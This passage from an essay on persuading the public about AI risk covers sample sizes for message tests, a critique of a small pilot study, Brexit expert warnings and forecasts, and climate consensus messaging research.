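Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Assuming the full effect is reasonable for people recruited through Prolific, since the experiments recruited there too, but the site has only about 110,000 active users in the United States. Talking to all of them would produce about 5,500 persuaded voters. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement with the $1 reward, and 73 of them said at least two things to the chatbot. At that rate, a million conversations would require showing the advertisement to about 113 million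 people. A campaigner who plans to spread understanding of AI risk through a chatbot should therefore find out how many people will use it before improving what it says.

### From an average effect to a number of people

Suppose that 1,000,000 people pay attention to the engineer's video about shutdown tests. Support for an off-switch law rises by 3 points among them, and one third of that rise is left after a month. The number of lasting changes is:

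1,000,000 × 0.03 × ⅓ = 10,000

The million in the example must be people who took in the message, which a view count doesn't measure. Coxon's post about extinction had 24 million views, but some people will have scrolled past it and others will have seen it more than once. If one view in ten represents a new person who pays attention, a video needs 10 million views to reach a million people.

Three points is about the average for ballot measures, and above the average for most of the advertisements described earlier. If the figure comes from an experiment that paid people to watch, the real effect may be much smaller. If it is 14% as large, as the median expert estimated, the 3 points become 0.42, and the 10,000 lasting changes become 1,400. The assumption that one-third of the effect lasts is close to what Chen and colleagues found on fees, where 5 of the original 13 points remained. On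 a broader measure of attitudes in the same experiment, however, more than half of the gain remained. How fast an effect decays depends on the message and on what people hear afterwards.

The 10,000 is also a net figure. A 3-point rise can mean that 3% of viewers moved towards the law and nobody moved away, or that 8% moved towards it and 5% moved away. In the second case, the campaign could have many new opponents who would not show up in the average.

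Ten thousand people spread among about 260 million American adults are far too few to affect a national poll, but if they all lived in a city whose council was deciding on a data centre, they could fill the public meetings for years. The same calculation can therefore support different decisions, depending on where the viewers live and what the campaign wants them to do.

### How to test a message

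Since theories predict poorly which messages work, campaigns that plan to spend heavily should test their messages first. Simulations by Hewitt and colleagues suggest that some campaigns should spend more than 10% of their media budget on testing. Experiments can also show whom to talk to. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reports that Working America used early field experiments to find persuadable voters, and that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than polling and intuition did.

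A test of the engineer's video could go as follows.

1. Before collecting any answers, write down the main outcome, the exact wording of its question, the number of participants and the date of the follow-up. Publishing this plan makes it harder to pick out a flattering result later.
2. Let chance decide who watches the engineer's video and who watches one of similar length on an unrelated subject. The second group is the control group.
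3. Ask both groups the same questions in the same order. Each outcome needs its own question, and at least one knowledge question should look for a mistake the video might cause.
4. Compare everyone assigned to the engineer's video with everyone assigned to the other one, including people who stopped watching. Leaving out the bored viewers would make the video look better than it is.
5. Put the same questions to both groups about a month later, and check whether more people have dropped out of one group than the other.
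6. Report all the outcomes, including those that did not change.

The first step matters because a survey with many questions will produce some impressive results by chance. Allcott and colleagues had nine main outcomes, and two of their results looked significant on their own, but neither did after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons.

The main outcome measured should also match the campaign's aim. In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) studied an $8.9 million advertising programme that tried to persuade people to vote for Joe Biden. They measured turnout and found no average effect, which is little evidence of whether the programme changed anyone's choice of candidate.

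Asking people which message they find most convincing cannot replace an experiment. Chen and colleagues note that how persuasive a message seems rarely matches how much it persuades. This is a reason to be cautious about best-worst ranking, in which respondents pick the most and least convincing of several messages.

### How many people a test needs

Two groups will give slightly different answers even if the message does nothing, because they contain different people, assigned by chance. The test needs enough people to distinguish a real effect from this noise. If about half of each group supports the law, and each group has *n* people, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of the noise) is √(0.5/*n*).

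Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. They also usually want 80% power, meaning that if the effect is real, four out of five such tests will detect it. To meet both standards, the true effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error. For an effect of size *d*, written as a proportion, this gives:

*n* = 2.8² × 0.5 / *d*²

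For a rise from 50% to 53%, *d* is 0.03 and *n* is about 4,400 in each group. For a rise from 50% to 60%, *n* is about 400. The last column of the table allows for people who don't return for the follow-up. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, 34% of participants were missing from the follow-up five weeks later.

| Effect to detect, starting from 50% | People needed per group | People to recruit per group if 34% drop out |
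|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 400 | 600 |
| 5 points | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| 3 points | 4,400 | 6,700 |
| 1 point | 39,000 | 59,000 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. If one third of a 3-point effect remains at the follow-up a month later, detecting it takes 39,000 people per group, which few organisations working on AI risk can afford. They can reduce the numbers by asking about the law before the video as well as after it, since someone's first answer helps to predict the second. If the two answers had a correlation of 0.64, as answers about AI's expected impact did in the Annenberg survey, the number needed would fall from 4,400 per group to about 2,600.

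A small organisation could also concentrate on measuring what people learn. A clear video should teach its main point to far more than 3% of its viewers, so 400 people per group may be enough to find out whether it does. To measure effects on policy support, several organisations could share one large test with a single control group, as climate change researchers have done in megastudies.

Small samples also tend to make a campaign overestimate its best message when it tests many and keeps the winner. If ten equally good messages are each shown to 400 people, chance alone will typically make the best performer look almost 4 points better than it is. The weekly experiments by Coppock and colleagues, which usually had 1,000 or 2,000 participants, show how widely results can vary by chance. On a five-point scale of how much people liked a candidate, the average effect was 0.05, but individual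 results ranged from nearly −0.5 to 0.43, a figure corrected in the researchers' *Errata*. A campaign can guard against this error by testing its winner again on new people.

### What Wilson's pilot can and can't show

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson tested whether a few minutes of reading could make people more concerned about catastrophic AI risk. The 100 participants, all in the United States, were 20 friends and relatives and 80 people recruited through Prolific. Each read one of four texts: one on experts' warnings, one on AI systems that take goals literally, an analogy about superintelligence, or a story about gradually losing control. Afterwards, 79% said the reading had made them more concerned, and 81% said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson concluded that public concern is "highly tractable", meaning easy to influence.

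The pilot randomly assigned people to read one of four texts, so it can compare them fairly. The story about losing control performed best, but with about 25 readers per text, the differences could easily be due to chance, as Wilson acknowledged. Wilson also published the texts, the questions and the full results, which makes the design easy to check.

The 79% is a different matter, because every participant read something about AI risk. Without a control group, we can't tell how concerned they would have been after reading something unrelated. The survey also asked whether the reading had changed their concern, not how concerned they were, and it asked right after they had read a text meant to raise it. Most people could guess the answer Wilson was hoping for, and 20 of the participants knew Wilson personally. The options also favored that answer, with three degrees of "more concerned" and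 only one "less concerned". The 79% is consistent with an average persuasion effect of 10 points, 1 point or even zero.

Wilson also reported a "medium" effect size of 0.228 and took it to mean that the texts had moderately raised concern. But that statistic measures how much the four texts differed from one another, so it would have been close to zero if all four had been equally powerful.

The pilot also didn't test knowledge, so the readers who became more concerned may not have understood why. One text said that people who know more about AI are generally more worried about catastrophe. The surveys of researchers are more mixed, so a reader persuaded by that sentence would have become more concerned for a doubtful reason.

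Even if a sample of 100 had been split evenly into a treatment group and a control group, the test could have reliably detected only an effect of about 28 points or more, which is larger than the open chatbot conversation achieved. Wilson's 80 Prolific participants cost $125.71, or $1.57 each. At that price, a test with 400 readers and 400 people in a control group would cost about $1,260 and could detect a 10-point effect. Detecting a 3-point effect would cost about $13,800, not including payments for a follow-up a month later.

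## Relying on facts and expert warnings: the Brexit referendum

The 2016 referendum on Britain's membership of the European Union is the best-known case of a campaign that relied on expert warnings and lost. On 23 June, 51.9% of voters chose to leave. Within a week, the climate campaigner George Marshall (2016) published *What Brexit teaches us about climate change communications*, which criticised the Remain campaign for assuming that statistical models and elite experts could settle the debate. He may be right about that campaign, but one lost vote is weak evidence that facts don't persuade, especially since many of the claims Remain presented as facts were forecasts.

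### What the Treasury told voters

The government wanted Britain to stay in the EU, and the Treasury, its finance ministry, supplied the main evidence. In April, the Treasury announced that leaving would cost each household £4,300 a year (HM Treasury, 2016). George Osborne, the minister in charge, said this loss would make Britain "permanently poorer".

To reach this number, the Treasury first estimated how much trade and foreign investment Britain would lose outside the EU. It then estimated how far productivity would fall as a result, assuming that a 10% drop in trade would reduce it by 2% to 3%. It used a model of the economy to turn these estimates into a loss of GDP, the country's total output. It calculated that if Britain left and negotiated a trade agreement like Canada's, GDP after 15 years would be 6.2% lower than if it had stayed. Dividing that loss by the number of households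 gave £4,300.

The headline left out most of what a voter needed to interpret the number. HM Treasury's full report gave a range of £3,200 to £5,400 for a Canada-style agreement, and central estimates of £2,600 and £5,200 for two other arrangements. GDP per household also differs from household income because it includes things like company profits. And "permanently poorer" meant poorer than if Britain stayed in the EU, not poorer than in 2016, though many people who heard it probably pictured a fall from what they already had. An economy that grows by 2% a year is about 35% larger after 15 years. If it were 6.2% smaller than that, it would still be 26% larger than when it started.

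The National Audit Office's *HM Treasury's economic analysis in the lead-up to the referendum* (2017) notes that the Treasury acknowledged uncertainty in the main text of the April report but not in the summary. In the foreword, Osborne called the analysis "economic facts".

A second analysis, in May, covered the first two years after the vote. HM Treasury's *Britain to enter recession with 500,000 UK jobs lost* predicted that a vote to leave would cause a year-long recession. Leave campaigners called such warnings "Project Fear". According to the BBC's *EU referendum*, the former chancellor Nigel Lawson accused the government of trying to "scare the pants" off voters, and the economist Patrick Minford said the Treasury had ignored the "upsides" of leaving.

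Few economists shared Minford's view. In *Leavers may not like economists but we are right about Brexit* (2016), Paul Johnson, head of the independent Institute for Fiscal Studies, cited a poll in which 90% of economists expected Brexit to damage the economy and 4% expected it to help. The free-market Institute of Economic Affairs replied in *Of experts and 'experts'* (2016) that the 90% referred to short-term damage, and that 72% expected long-term harm. Neither percentage supported the £4,300 figure, because economists agreed much more about the direction of the effect than about its size. In the studies that the National Audit Office compared, central estimates for a Canada-style agreement ranged from a 1.2% to a 7.9% loss of GDP.

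Johnson also wrote that the poll implied a 90% chance of Britain being worse off. That is a mistake, because the share of experts who expect something is not its probability. If every economist thought damage was 60% likely, 100% of them would say they expected it.

### Which claims voters believed

A week before the vote, Ipsos asked 1,257 adults whether campaign claims were true or false (*Immigration is now the top issue for voters in the EU referendum*).

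| Claim | Supports | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Britain stays, it will pay billions to bail out eurozone countries | Leave | 48% | 40% |
| Britain sends £350 million a week to the EU | Leave | 47% | 39% |
| If Britain stays, the EU will fast-track Turkey into membership | Leave | 45% | 45% |
| If Britain stays, migrants will pose a higher risk of sex attacks on women | Leave | 28% | 62% |
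| Leaving will put Europe's peace and stability at risk | Remain | 32% | 59% |
| Leaving will put Northern Ireland's stability at risk | Remain | 21% | 61% |
| Leaving will cost households £4,300 a year and make them permanently poorer | Remain | 17% | 70% |

The £350 million figure was misleading because it ignored Britain's rebate, a discount on its payments, and the money the EU spent in Britain on farming, science and poorer regions. Stone (2016) reported in *Nearly half of Britons believe Vote Leave's false '£350 million a week'* that the head of the UK Statistics Authority had publicly criticised it. Two years later, 42% of people who had heard the claim still believed it, according to King's College London's *Brexit misperceptions* (2018).

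The two questions differed, so the answers don't show that voters preferred a false number to a true one. The £350 million claim described the present, while the £4,300 question combined an exact sum with a prediction that the loss would be permanent, as the wording in What UK Thinks' *Do you think that UK households will lose £4,300 per year* (2016) shows. Anyone who expected to lose £1,000 a year had to answer "false". In the same Ipsos poll, 32% said they personally would be worse off five years after a vote to leave, nearly twice the share who accepted the £4,300 figure.

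Nearly half of voters believed the predictions about Turkey and the bailouts, so voters didn't reject all predictions. These may have been easier to believe because newspapers had been running similar stories for years. Some people probably also believed a claim because it came from the side they had already chosen. In the King's College survey, about 65% of Leave supporters in the two main parties believed the £350 million claim, compared with 20% of Labour's Remain supporters. A poll like this can't distinguish people who supported Leave because they believed the claim from people who believed the claim because they already supported Leave.

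### An experiment on the arguments

An experiment carried out before the campaign began gives better evidence about persuasion. In *For and Against Brexit* (2018), Goodwin, Hix and Pickup asked a sample of British adults in autumn 2015 how they would vote, and 5,333 of them answered again about two weeks later. Before answering again, eight randomly assigned groups read a short text containing one cultural, one economic and one political argument, each either for or against the EU. Each group read a different one of the eight possible combinations, and a ninth group read nothing. The researchers then compared how much each group's answers had changed.

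Reading three pro-EU arguments raised support for Remain by 5.2 points and reduced support for Leave by 3.6 points. Reading two pro-EU arguments and one anti-EU argument raised support for Remain by 2.3 points. Three anti-EU arguments had no detectable effect on the sample as a whole. The gains for Remain came largely from people who had been undecided, and very few people switched sides.

Goodwin, Hix and Pickup explain the difference by saying that the anti-EU arguments were already "priced in", meaning that voters had already taken them into account. After some forty years of hostile coverage of the EU, reading these arguments again changed little. The benefits of membership had received far less attention. This fits the finding from American campaigns that information persuades most when it is new to the audience. A claim can therefore be widely believed and still win few new votes.

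The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but not strong. Each group had about 590 people, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of one or two points from the anti-EU arguments. When the effects of pro-EU and anti-EU arguments were compared directly, pro-EU arguments had a larger effect on the Remain vote, but the difference was only just statistically significant. There was no clear difference for the Leave vote. Conservative supporters, who had presumably heard the anti-EU case more than most people, moved towards Leave after reading three anti-EU arguments, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. But that result comes from a subgroup and may be due to chance.

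Mixed texts may have produced a smaller gain because the anti-EU argument weakened the others, as a rival campaign would, or simply because they contained two pro-EU arguments instead of three.

The experiment showed that arguments could still change how people intended to vote on a subject the country had debated for decades, and that the economic argument for the EU worked about as well as the cultural and political ones. It did not test whether voters listen to experts, because the texts named no sources. It measured voting intentions immediately after reading, so nobody knows how long the gains lasted. Goodwin, Hix and Pickup suggest that Remain may have been wrong to concentrate on economic costs, but the experiment can't settle this, and it did not compare a warning about leaving with a positive case for staying.

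### Why the warnings convinced so few people

We can't tell from the referendum result whether the economic warnings worked, because nobody knows how Britain would have voted without them. Remain might otherwise have won only 44%, in which case the warnings helped a great deal. Remain's share in the Ipsos polls fell from 57% in May to 47% in mid-June, after adjusting for a change in method, but this doesn't prove that the warnings backfired. Over the same month, the share of voters naming immigration as one of the most important issues rose from 28% to 33%, and both campaigns were doing many other things. Divisions among Conservative MPs and the Labour leader's unenthusiastic support for staying didn't help Remain either.

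One common explanation for the low belief in the £4,300 claim is that voters had stopped trusting economists. Michael Gove, a leader of the Leave campaign, said that people had "had enough of experts". In France Stratégie's *Why Are Voters Ignoring Experts?* (2016), the economist Jean Pisani-Ferry gave three reasons. Economists had failed to warn of the 2008 financial crisis, they seemed biased in favour of open borders and free trade, and they talked about gains to the whole economy while neglecting the people who lost. He found the last reason the most convincing. A family cannot learn from a national GDP forecast what will happen to its own wages, rent or place on a hospital waiting list.

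Surveys do show distrust of economists, particularly among Leave voters. In a 2019 poll of 1,641 people reported by Birdi, Lait and Cliffe, 51% of Leave voters and 23% of Remain voters distrusted economists' opinions on the world economy. About a quarter of Leave voters thought economists based their comments on their political affiliations. But the poll came three years after the referendum, and people may distrust economists partly because economists told them they were wrong. The IEA article also describes survey evidence that voters accepted the warning about the first five years and rejected only the one about the long run. If so, they were choosing which expert claims to believe.

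Other voters may have believed the warning and voted Leave anyway. In a column for CEPR, a network of economists, David Miles argued that a rational voter could accept a lower income in return for not being bound by EU decisions. Economics can't determine how much that independence is worth. Miles didn't think it was worth the lost income, but he rejected the idea that people who disagreed must have misunderstood the economics. Ipsos polling fits his account, since 52% of likely Leave voters named immigration as an important issue and only 18% named the economy. But his account can't be the whole explanation, because 31% of all respondents expected to be better off after leaving.

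The IEA article instead blames economists for claiming expertise they didn't have. The long-run cost of Brexit depended on which trade deals Britain would sign, which rules it would abolish, and what would happen to the EU if Britain stayed. Economists had no special ability to predict these. The author, who had disagreed with most economists about the long run, thought voters saw this and were right to use their own judgment. The article is right that the cost depended on politics, and the Treasury's estimates were twice as high for one possible arrangement as for another. But not knowing which agreement Britain would get is no reason to think that leaving would cost nothing. Every study the National Audit Office compared for a Canada-style agreement found a loss.

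The number itself may also have been a problem. It was exact, it was 15 years away, and it was larger than most other estimates at the time, though economists who checked it for The Conversation's *Fact Check* considered it credible. Being exact can't have been fatal, because £350 million was exact too. But a voter could repeat the £350 million without knowing anything about economic models, while the £4,300 made sense only as a comparison between two imagined versions of 2030. The Treasury could have written:

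> Nearly all studies find that Britain would be poorer outside the EU than inside it, but they disagree about how much. We estimate that if Britain leaves and gets a deal like Canada's, its economy in 2030 will be 5% to 8% smaller than if it stays. The economy would probably still be bigger than it is today, but there would be less money for wages and public services than if Britain stayed.

Nobody knows whether this would have won more votes, but it would have been harder to dismiss. Voters who believed it would also have understood what the Treasury had found.

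No survey has separated these explanations, and they probably apply to different people. Many Leave voters said before the vote that they cared more about other things, so that explanation has the best support. A clearer economic forecast would have informed those voters better without changing their decision.

### How the forecasts turned out

The predicted recession did not happen. LSE's *Project Fear was groundless* (2018) put economic growth at 1.9% in 2016 and about 1.8% in 2017. The table compares the milder of the Treasury's two scenarios with what happened.

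| Measure | Treasury's scenario, compared with staying | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Recession | Lasting a year | None |
| Unemployment rate | 1.6 points higher | Fell to 4.3% by October 2017 |
| Value of the pound | 12% lower | Fell 13% in a year |
| GDP | 3.6% lower after two years | An estimated 1.7% to 2.5% lower by 2018 |

The Treasury told the National Audit Office that it had modelled scenarios rather than made a forecast. It had assumed that the Bank of England would do nothing and that the government would start the formal process of leaving at once. The Bank instead halved interest rates and offered banks cheap funding that could support £100 billion of lending, while the government waited nine months. These assumptions may explain much of the error. But the Treasury mentioned neither of them in its news story, and wrote in the headline that Britain would "enter recession".

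Forecasters who were more careful got little credit for it. Mark Carney, the governor of the Bank of England, had called a recession one of several possibilities, according to Full Fact's *Has there been a recession since the EU referendum?*. But in 2017 the Leave-supporting MP Jacob Rees-Mogg claimed that Carney had warned there would be a recession and had been "completely wrong".

The vote still seems to have slowed the economy. Full Fact's *How accurate have Brexit forecasts been since the referendum?* (2018) reports that forecasters had on average expected the economy to grow 6.5% between 2015 and 2018 if Britain stayed, but it grew 4.9%. The slowdown was gradual. The OBR, the government's independent forecaster, reported in *Post-referendum forecast judgements* (2018) that by the end of 2017, growth since the vote was only 0.6 percentage points weaker than it had expected beforehand.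 Slower growth is harder to notice than a lost job, because people can't see the growth that would have happened if the vote had gone the other way.

The long-run warnings have proved more accurate. *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (Bloom, Bunn and colleagues, 2025) estimated that by 2025 Brexit had made GDP 6% to 8% lower than it would otherwise have been. The higher figure comes from comparing Britain with 33 similar countries. It may also reflect other differences between the countries, such as lasting effects of the pandemic, and one version of the comparison depends heavily on the United States, which grew quickly. The lower figure comes from comparing British firms that had close ties to the EU with those that had few. That comparison assumes that firms without such ties lost nothing, so the figure is probably too low.

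Before the vote, economists forecast an average long-run loss of about 4% of GDP. Bloom and colleagues found that this was close to the actual loss by 2021 but too small for 2025, perhaps because hardly anyone expected leaving to take so long. The Treasury had forecast a 6.2% loss after 15 years, which was already within Bloom and colleagues' estimated range after nine. The IEA was right that the cost would depend on politics, but politics seems to have made it larger.

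The size of the loss is still in dispute. According to the Institute for Government, the official estimate is about 4% of GDP, half the highest figures. The economist Julian Jessop, in *What the NBER gets wrong on the 'Economic Impact of Brexit'*, accepts that uncertainty was costly but thinks the NBER paper relies too much on prior assumptions. A later version by Bloom and colleagues reduced the top estimate for lost investment from 18% to 13% but kept the same range for GDP. At the Treasury's rate of about £690 per household for each 1% of GDP, a loss of 4% to 8% comes to between £2,800 and £5,500 a year, so the claim that 70% of voters called false may turn out to be roughly right.

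If the IEA was right about what voters believed, they accepted the short-run warning, which was badly exaggerated, and rejected the long-run one, which was much more accurate. The failed recession forecast may have damaged trust in both warnings. In the survey that Birdi and colleagues described, 45% of Leave voters and 28% of Remain voters said they had become more sceptical of economists since the referendum. The survey doesn't establish why, but the widely publicised forecast of a recession that didn't happen is an obvious possible cause.

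### What carries over to AI

A campaigner who predicts mass unemployment within two years and a loss of control over AI within fifteen encourages people to judge the second prediction by the first, because the first is tested sooner. Yet the arguments for the two are quite different. If the case for the near-term prediction is weak, the campaigner can protect the credibility of the longer-term one by leaving the near-term one out.

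A warning can also fail to come true because people acted on it, as the Bank of England did. Suppose an AI company warns that its new model could help criminals break into hospital computers, and hospitals repair the flaws in time. Most of the public will notice only that nothing happened. The company should say in advance what would prevent the harm, for example by warning of attacks "unless hospitals install these updates by March". If the attacks don't come, people can then find out whether the updates were the reason.

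AI researchers can overreach in the same way as economists. The engineer who made the video about shutdown tests knows what the models did, but may know no more than many viewers about the business and politics that determine whether a company would sell such a model anyway or a government would stop it. In the video, the engineer could explain the test results and leave those predictions to someone who has studied how companies and regulators behave.

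In other ways, people warning about AI are in a weaker position than the economists were. Nearly all economists agreed that leaving the EU would do some economic damage, whereas prominent AI researchers disagree about whether catastrophe is a serious risk. A headline number for the risk of extinction would have all the problems of the £4,300 figure and would also lack that basic agreement among experts.

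The "priced in" effect could help either side in a debate about AI. If Americans are as used to general warnings about AI as British voters were to criticism of the EU, new arguments for AI's benefits might be unusually persuasive, which would help opponents of regulation. But unfamiliar explanations of the danger might also be unusually persuasive, and no experiment seems to have compared the two kinds of argument.

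A referendum also makes voters choose between two options on a single day, and Remain needed a majority. Campaigners for AI safety rules in the United States already have majority support in most polls. Goodwin, Hix and Pickup suggest that familiar arguments may maintain existing opinion even when they can't change it, so repeating them could still help a campaign that is ahead.

British voters have also been able to judge Brexit by living through it. In June 2026, 57% told YouGov that leaving had been wrong and 30% that it had been right, according to The Next Web's *The Brexit bill comes due* (2026). People who dismiss a warning about AI fraud or job losses can likewise change their minds if the harm occurs. Nobody could do so after human extinction, so anyone warning of it has to rely on evidence that people can examine beforehand, such as the shutdown tests.

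## Saying that experts agree: lessons from climate change

Climate campaigners have often used consensus messages, which state how many experts accept a claim. The best-known example is that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change. In experiments on tens of thousands of people, this message has reliably corrected beliefs about how many scientists agree, but it has changed beliefs about the climate much less, and support for policies hardly at all. A similar message about AI would also need a claim that AI experts agree on.

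### From a number to a change of mind

Many Americans underestimate how much climate scientists agree. In a 2014 survey, only 12% put the agreement at 90% or more. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) propose that learning the true figure should make people more likely to believe that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, since people who are unsure about a scientific question tend to rely on what experts think. Those beliefs should make them worry more, and the beliefs and the worry together should make them support action. This is called the gateway belief model because the message is supposed to affect everything else through people's estimate of expert agreement.

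The researchers tested the model on 1,104 Americans, who estimated the agreement among scientists and gave their own views on scales from 0 to 100. Most of them then saw one of 11 versions of the 97% message, such as a plain sentence, a pie chart or a metaphor, while a control group saw none. Everyone answered the questions again afterward. The published results include the size of the effect at each step in the model, and multiplying these sizes shows how much of the message's effect should reach the last step.

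1. The message raised people's estimate of scientific agreement by 12.8 points, compared with the control group.
2. Each extra point on that estimate went with 0.12 points more belief that climate change is happening and 0.15 points more belief that humans cause it. A rise of 12.8 points therefore adds about 1.5 and 1.9 points.
3. Worry depended on the estimate of agreement and on both beliefs: 12.8 × 0.07 + 1.5 × 0.07 + 1.9 × 0.13 ≈ 1.3 points.
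4. Support for action depended on both beliefs and on worry: 1.5 × 0.08 + 1.9 × 0.08 + 1.3 × 0.19 ≈ 0.5 points.

If the model is right, correcting people's beliefs about scientists by 13 points raises their support for action by about half a point out of 100. Average support across the whole experiment rose by 1.7 points between the two rounds of questions, but by the model's estimates, the message accounts for less than a third of that increase.

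Random assignment fully protects only the first link, from the message to the estimate, because people weren't randomly assigned to raise their estimates. Those who read more carefully, or who like to give the answers a researcher seems to want, may raise all their answers together. That would produce the same pattern even if beliefs about scientists had no effect on worry.

In *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017), Kahan, of Yale Law School, reanalysed the data. He found that people who saw the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their climate beliefs or their support for action, and he argued that a badly specified statistical model had obscured this. Kahan was right that the experiment hadn't shown that the message raises support, but the experiment was too small to rule out a small effect. If the control group was about as large as each of the 11 message groups,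 it had roughly 90 people. A comparison of that size would reliably detect only a change of about 4 points in support, and would almost certainly miss a change of half a point.

Van der Linden and two colleagues later repeated the experiment with 6,301 people and reported in *The gateway belief model* that the results again fitted the theory. The larger sample makes the pattern more certain, but the evidence for the later links still comes from comparing people who happened to change their estimate of expert agreement with those who didn't.

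### Where the chain weakens

In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested the consensus message on 10,527 people. A third saw the 97% message, a third saw a control message, and the rest saw the 97% message plus the fact that 88% of the climate experts in one survey considered climate change a crisis.

The table gives standardised effects for the plain 97% message, which are the differences between group averages divided by the typical spread of people's answers. The last column converts them into percentage points for a question to which half the control group would say yes.

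| Outcome | Standardised effect | Rough equivalent in points |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 18 |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 4 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 2 |
| Worry | 0.05 | 2 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 1 |

Most of the effect disappears after the first step. People accept the new figure for how many scientists agree but largely keep their own view of climate change. In other studies, the corrected estimate was still detectable days or weeks later, so people aren't just repeating a number they read a minute earlier.

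The result for public action is less certain than it looks, because the plausible range runs from −0.03 to 0.08, so the true effect could be as high as 3 points. The participants, recruited through social media, were also unusually well informed. About two-thirds had a university degree, and before seeing any message the average participant put the agreement at 85%. People who start with a lower estimate have more to learn, and the message corrected their estimates more. Many of these people were on the political right or distrusted climate scientists, two groups that some psychologists had expected to reject the message.

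Telling participants that 88% of experts see a climate crisis did not further increase worry or support. Participants had already guessed 84%, on average, so they learned little from the true figure. Većkalov and colleagues also suggest that 88% may be too low to persuade, because even a little visible dissent weakens a consensus message. That would be a serious problem for consensus messages about AI, because experts disagree far more about the risk of catastrophe.

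Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, show the same drop. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines. The average effect was 0.55 on people's estimates of scientific agreement and 0.12 on their belief in the facts. *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States* (Rode, Dent and colleagues, 2021) combined 76 American experiments on climate messages of every kind. Consensus messages had an average effect of 0.09 on climate attitudes. The average effect of all the messages on support for policy was 0.01.

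A newer meta-analysis, *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025), by Rode, van der Linden and two others, is more encouraging. It combined nine studies with 12,975 participants and found that consensus messages do increase support for public action. This analysis estimated an indirect effect, the change in support that comes through beliefs and worry, while the 2021 analysis compared the support of people who saw a message with that of people who didn't.

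Indirect effects can also be negative. Some critics think consensus messages cause reactance, the irritation people feel when someone seems to be telling them what to think. Rode (2022) describes a study in which reactance had a negative indirect effect on support for climate policy. Van der Linden and others replied that reactance matters only if it changes people's attitudes. This is a good answer, but it applies equally to positive indirect effects. Campaigners need to know the message's total effect, which for policy support is close to zero on average. The effect may vary between countries. In a 63-country experiment, the message raised policy support in Romania and lowered it in Canada, according to Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024), though with that many countries, some of the differences will be due to chance.

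### Ten famous messages in one experiment

Researchers have usually tested climate messages one at a time, on different audiences and with different questions, which makes the messages hard to compare. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) first tested three highly cited strategies in five replications with 3,216 participants. They found only limited evidence that these strategies are persuasive.

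They then tested the ten most-cited strategies against each other on 13,544 Americans. The journal accepted their plan in principle in August 2023, before the results existed, so it couldn't later reject the study for having uninteresting results.

Six of the ten messages changed more than one of the attitudes the researchers had said they would measure. The effects ranged from 1 to 4 points, similar to those of the political advertisements and leaflets described earlier, and varied little between supporters of different parties. This is some evidence against theories that recommend a separate message for each political audience, which is good news for a small organisation that can afford only one.

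In ScienceUpFirst's *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, the most successful message combined the scientific consensus with inoculation, here a warning about the fake debates that people use to cast doubt on the consensus. A message about keeping American land pure also had a large effect by the study's standards. Because the most successful message combined two elements, its success doesn't show how much the consensus contributed. If the groups were of similar size, each had about 1,200 people, so the order of the best messages could easily change if the study were repeated.

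The experiment couldn't establish why the best messages worked, because each changed several beliefs or feelings at once. The gateway belief model predicts that when people learn that experts agree, they become more likely to believe the claim, then worry more about the problem, and then support action. Changing several of these together is consistent with that sequence, but also with many others.

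No message increased donations to environmental causes. Donating is a harder test of whether people have changed their priorities than answering a survey, because it costs money. This result leaves open whether any message lowered donations. One AI-written summary says that a consensus message did, but the abstract says only that none raised them. Communicators should not repeat the summary's claim unless they find it in the paper's results.

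### Facts that experts share and choices they don't

Some critics think campaigners should spend less time on the consensus even if the message works. In *Beyond counting climate consensus*, Pearce, Grundmann, Hulme and others argue that repeating a minimal claim such as "humans cause global warming" distracts from more urgent questions of values and policy. They want public debate to concentrate on those questions. Two people can both accept the 97% figure and still disagree about whether to tax petrol, build nuclear power stations or spend money on flood defences, and about who should pay.

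Supporters of consensus messages reply that many people still don't know that climate scientists agree, and that organised opponents of climate policy have worked hard to keep it that way. Rode and colleagues found that messages designed to make people doubt climate change had an average effect of 0.29, more than three times the 0.08 for messages designed to increase belief. If doubt spreads so easily, public belief may fall when campaigners stop mentioning the consensus. Critics object that public understanding barely improved during years of consensus campaigns, but van der Linden and colleagues think this is because too few people heard the message while misinformation was increasing. Scientific American's *How to Combat Distrust of Science* claims that stating the consensus can "neutralize" the worldviews that divide people.

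That last claim goes too far, since the message narrows disagreement about what scientists think much more than disagreement about what to do. On policy, the evidence supports the critics. But if the aim is accurate understanding, correcting a false belief about scientists is worthwhile even when nobody's vote changes, and few messages of any kind have corrected one so reliably. Stating the consensus also takes five seconds, so campaigners can include it and spend the rest of their time on values and policy, provided they don't expect it to settle those questions.

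### The 2023 statement on extinction

The closest thing to a consensus message on AI risk is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. It said the world should make it "a global priority" to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, as with other large-scale dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

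The statement gives no probability or date and recommends no particular policy, so people with very different estimates could sign it. It is good evidence that many prominent people in AI share a concern, but it doesn't show what proportion of experts do, because nobody knows how many read it and decided not to sign. The 97% figure for climate change is a proportion of scientists, and adding more signatures to the statement would not produce a comparable figure.

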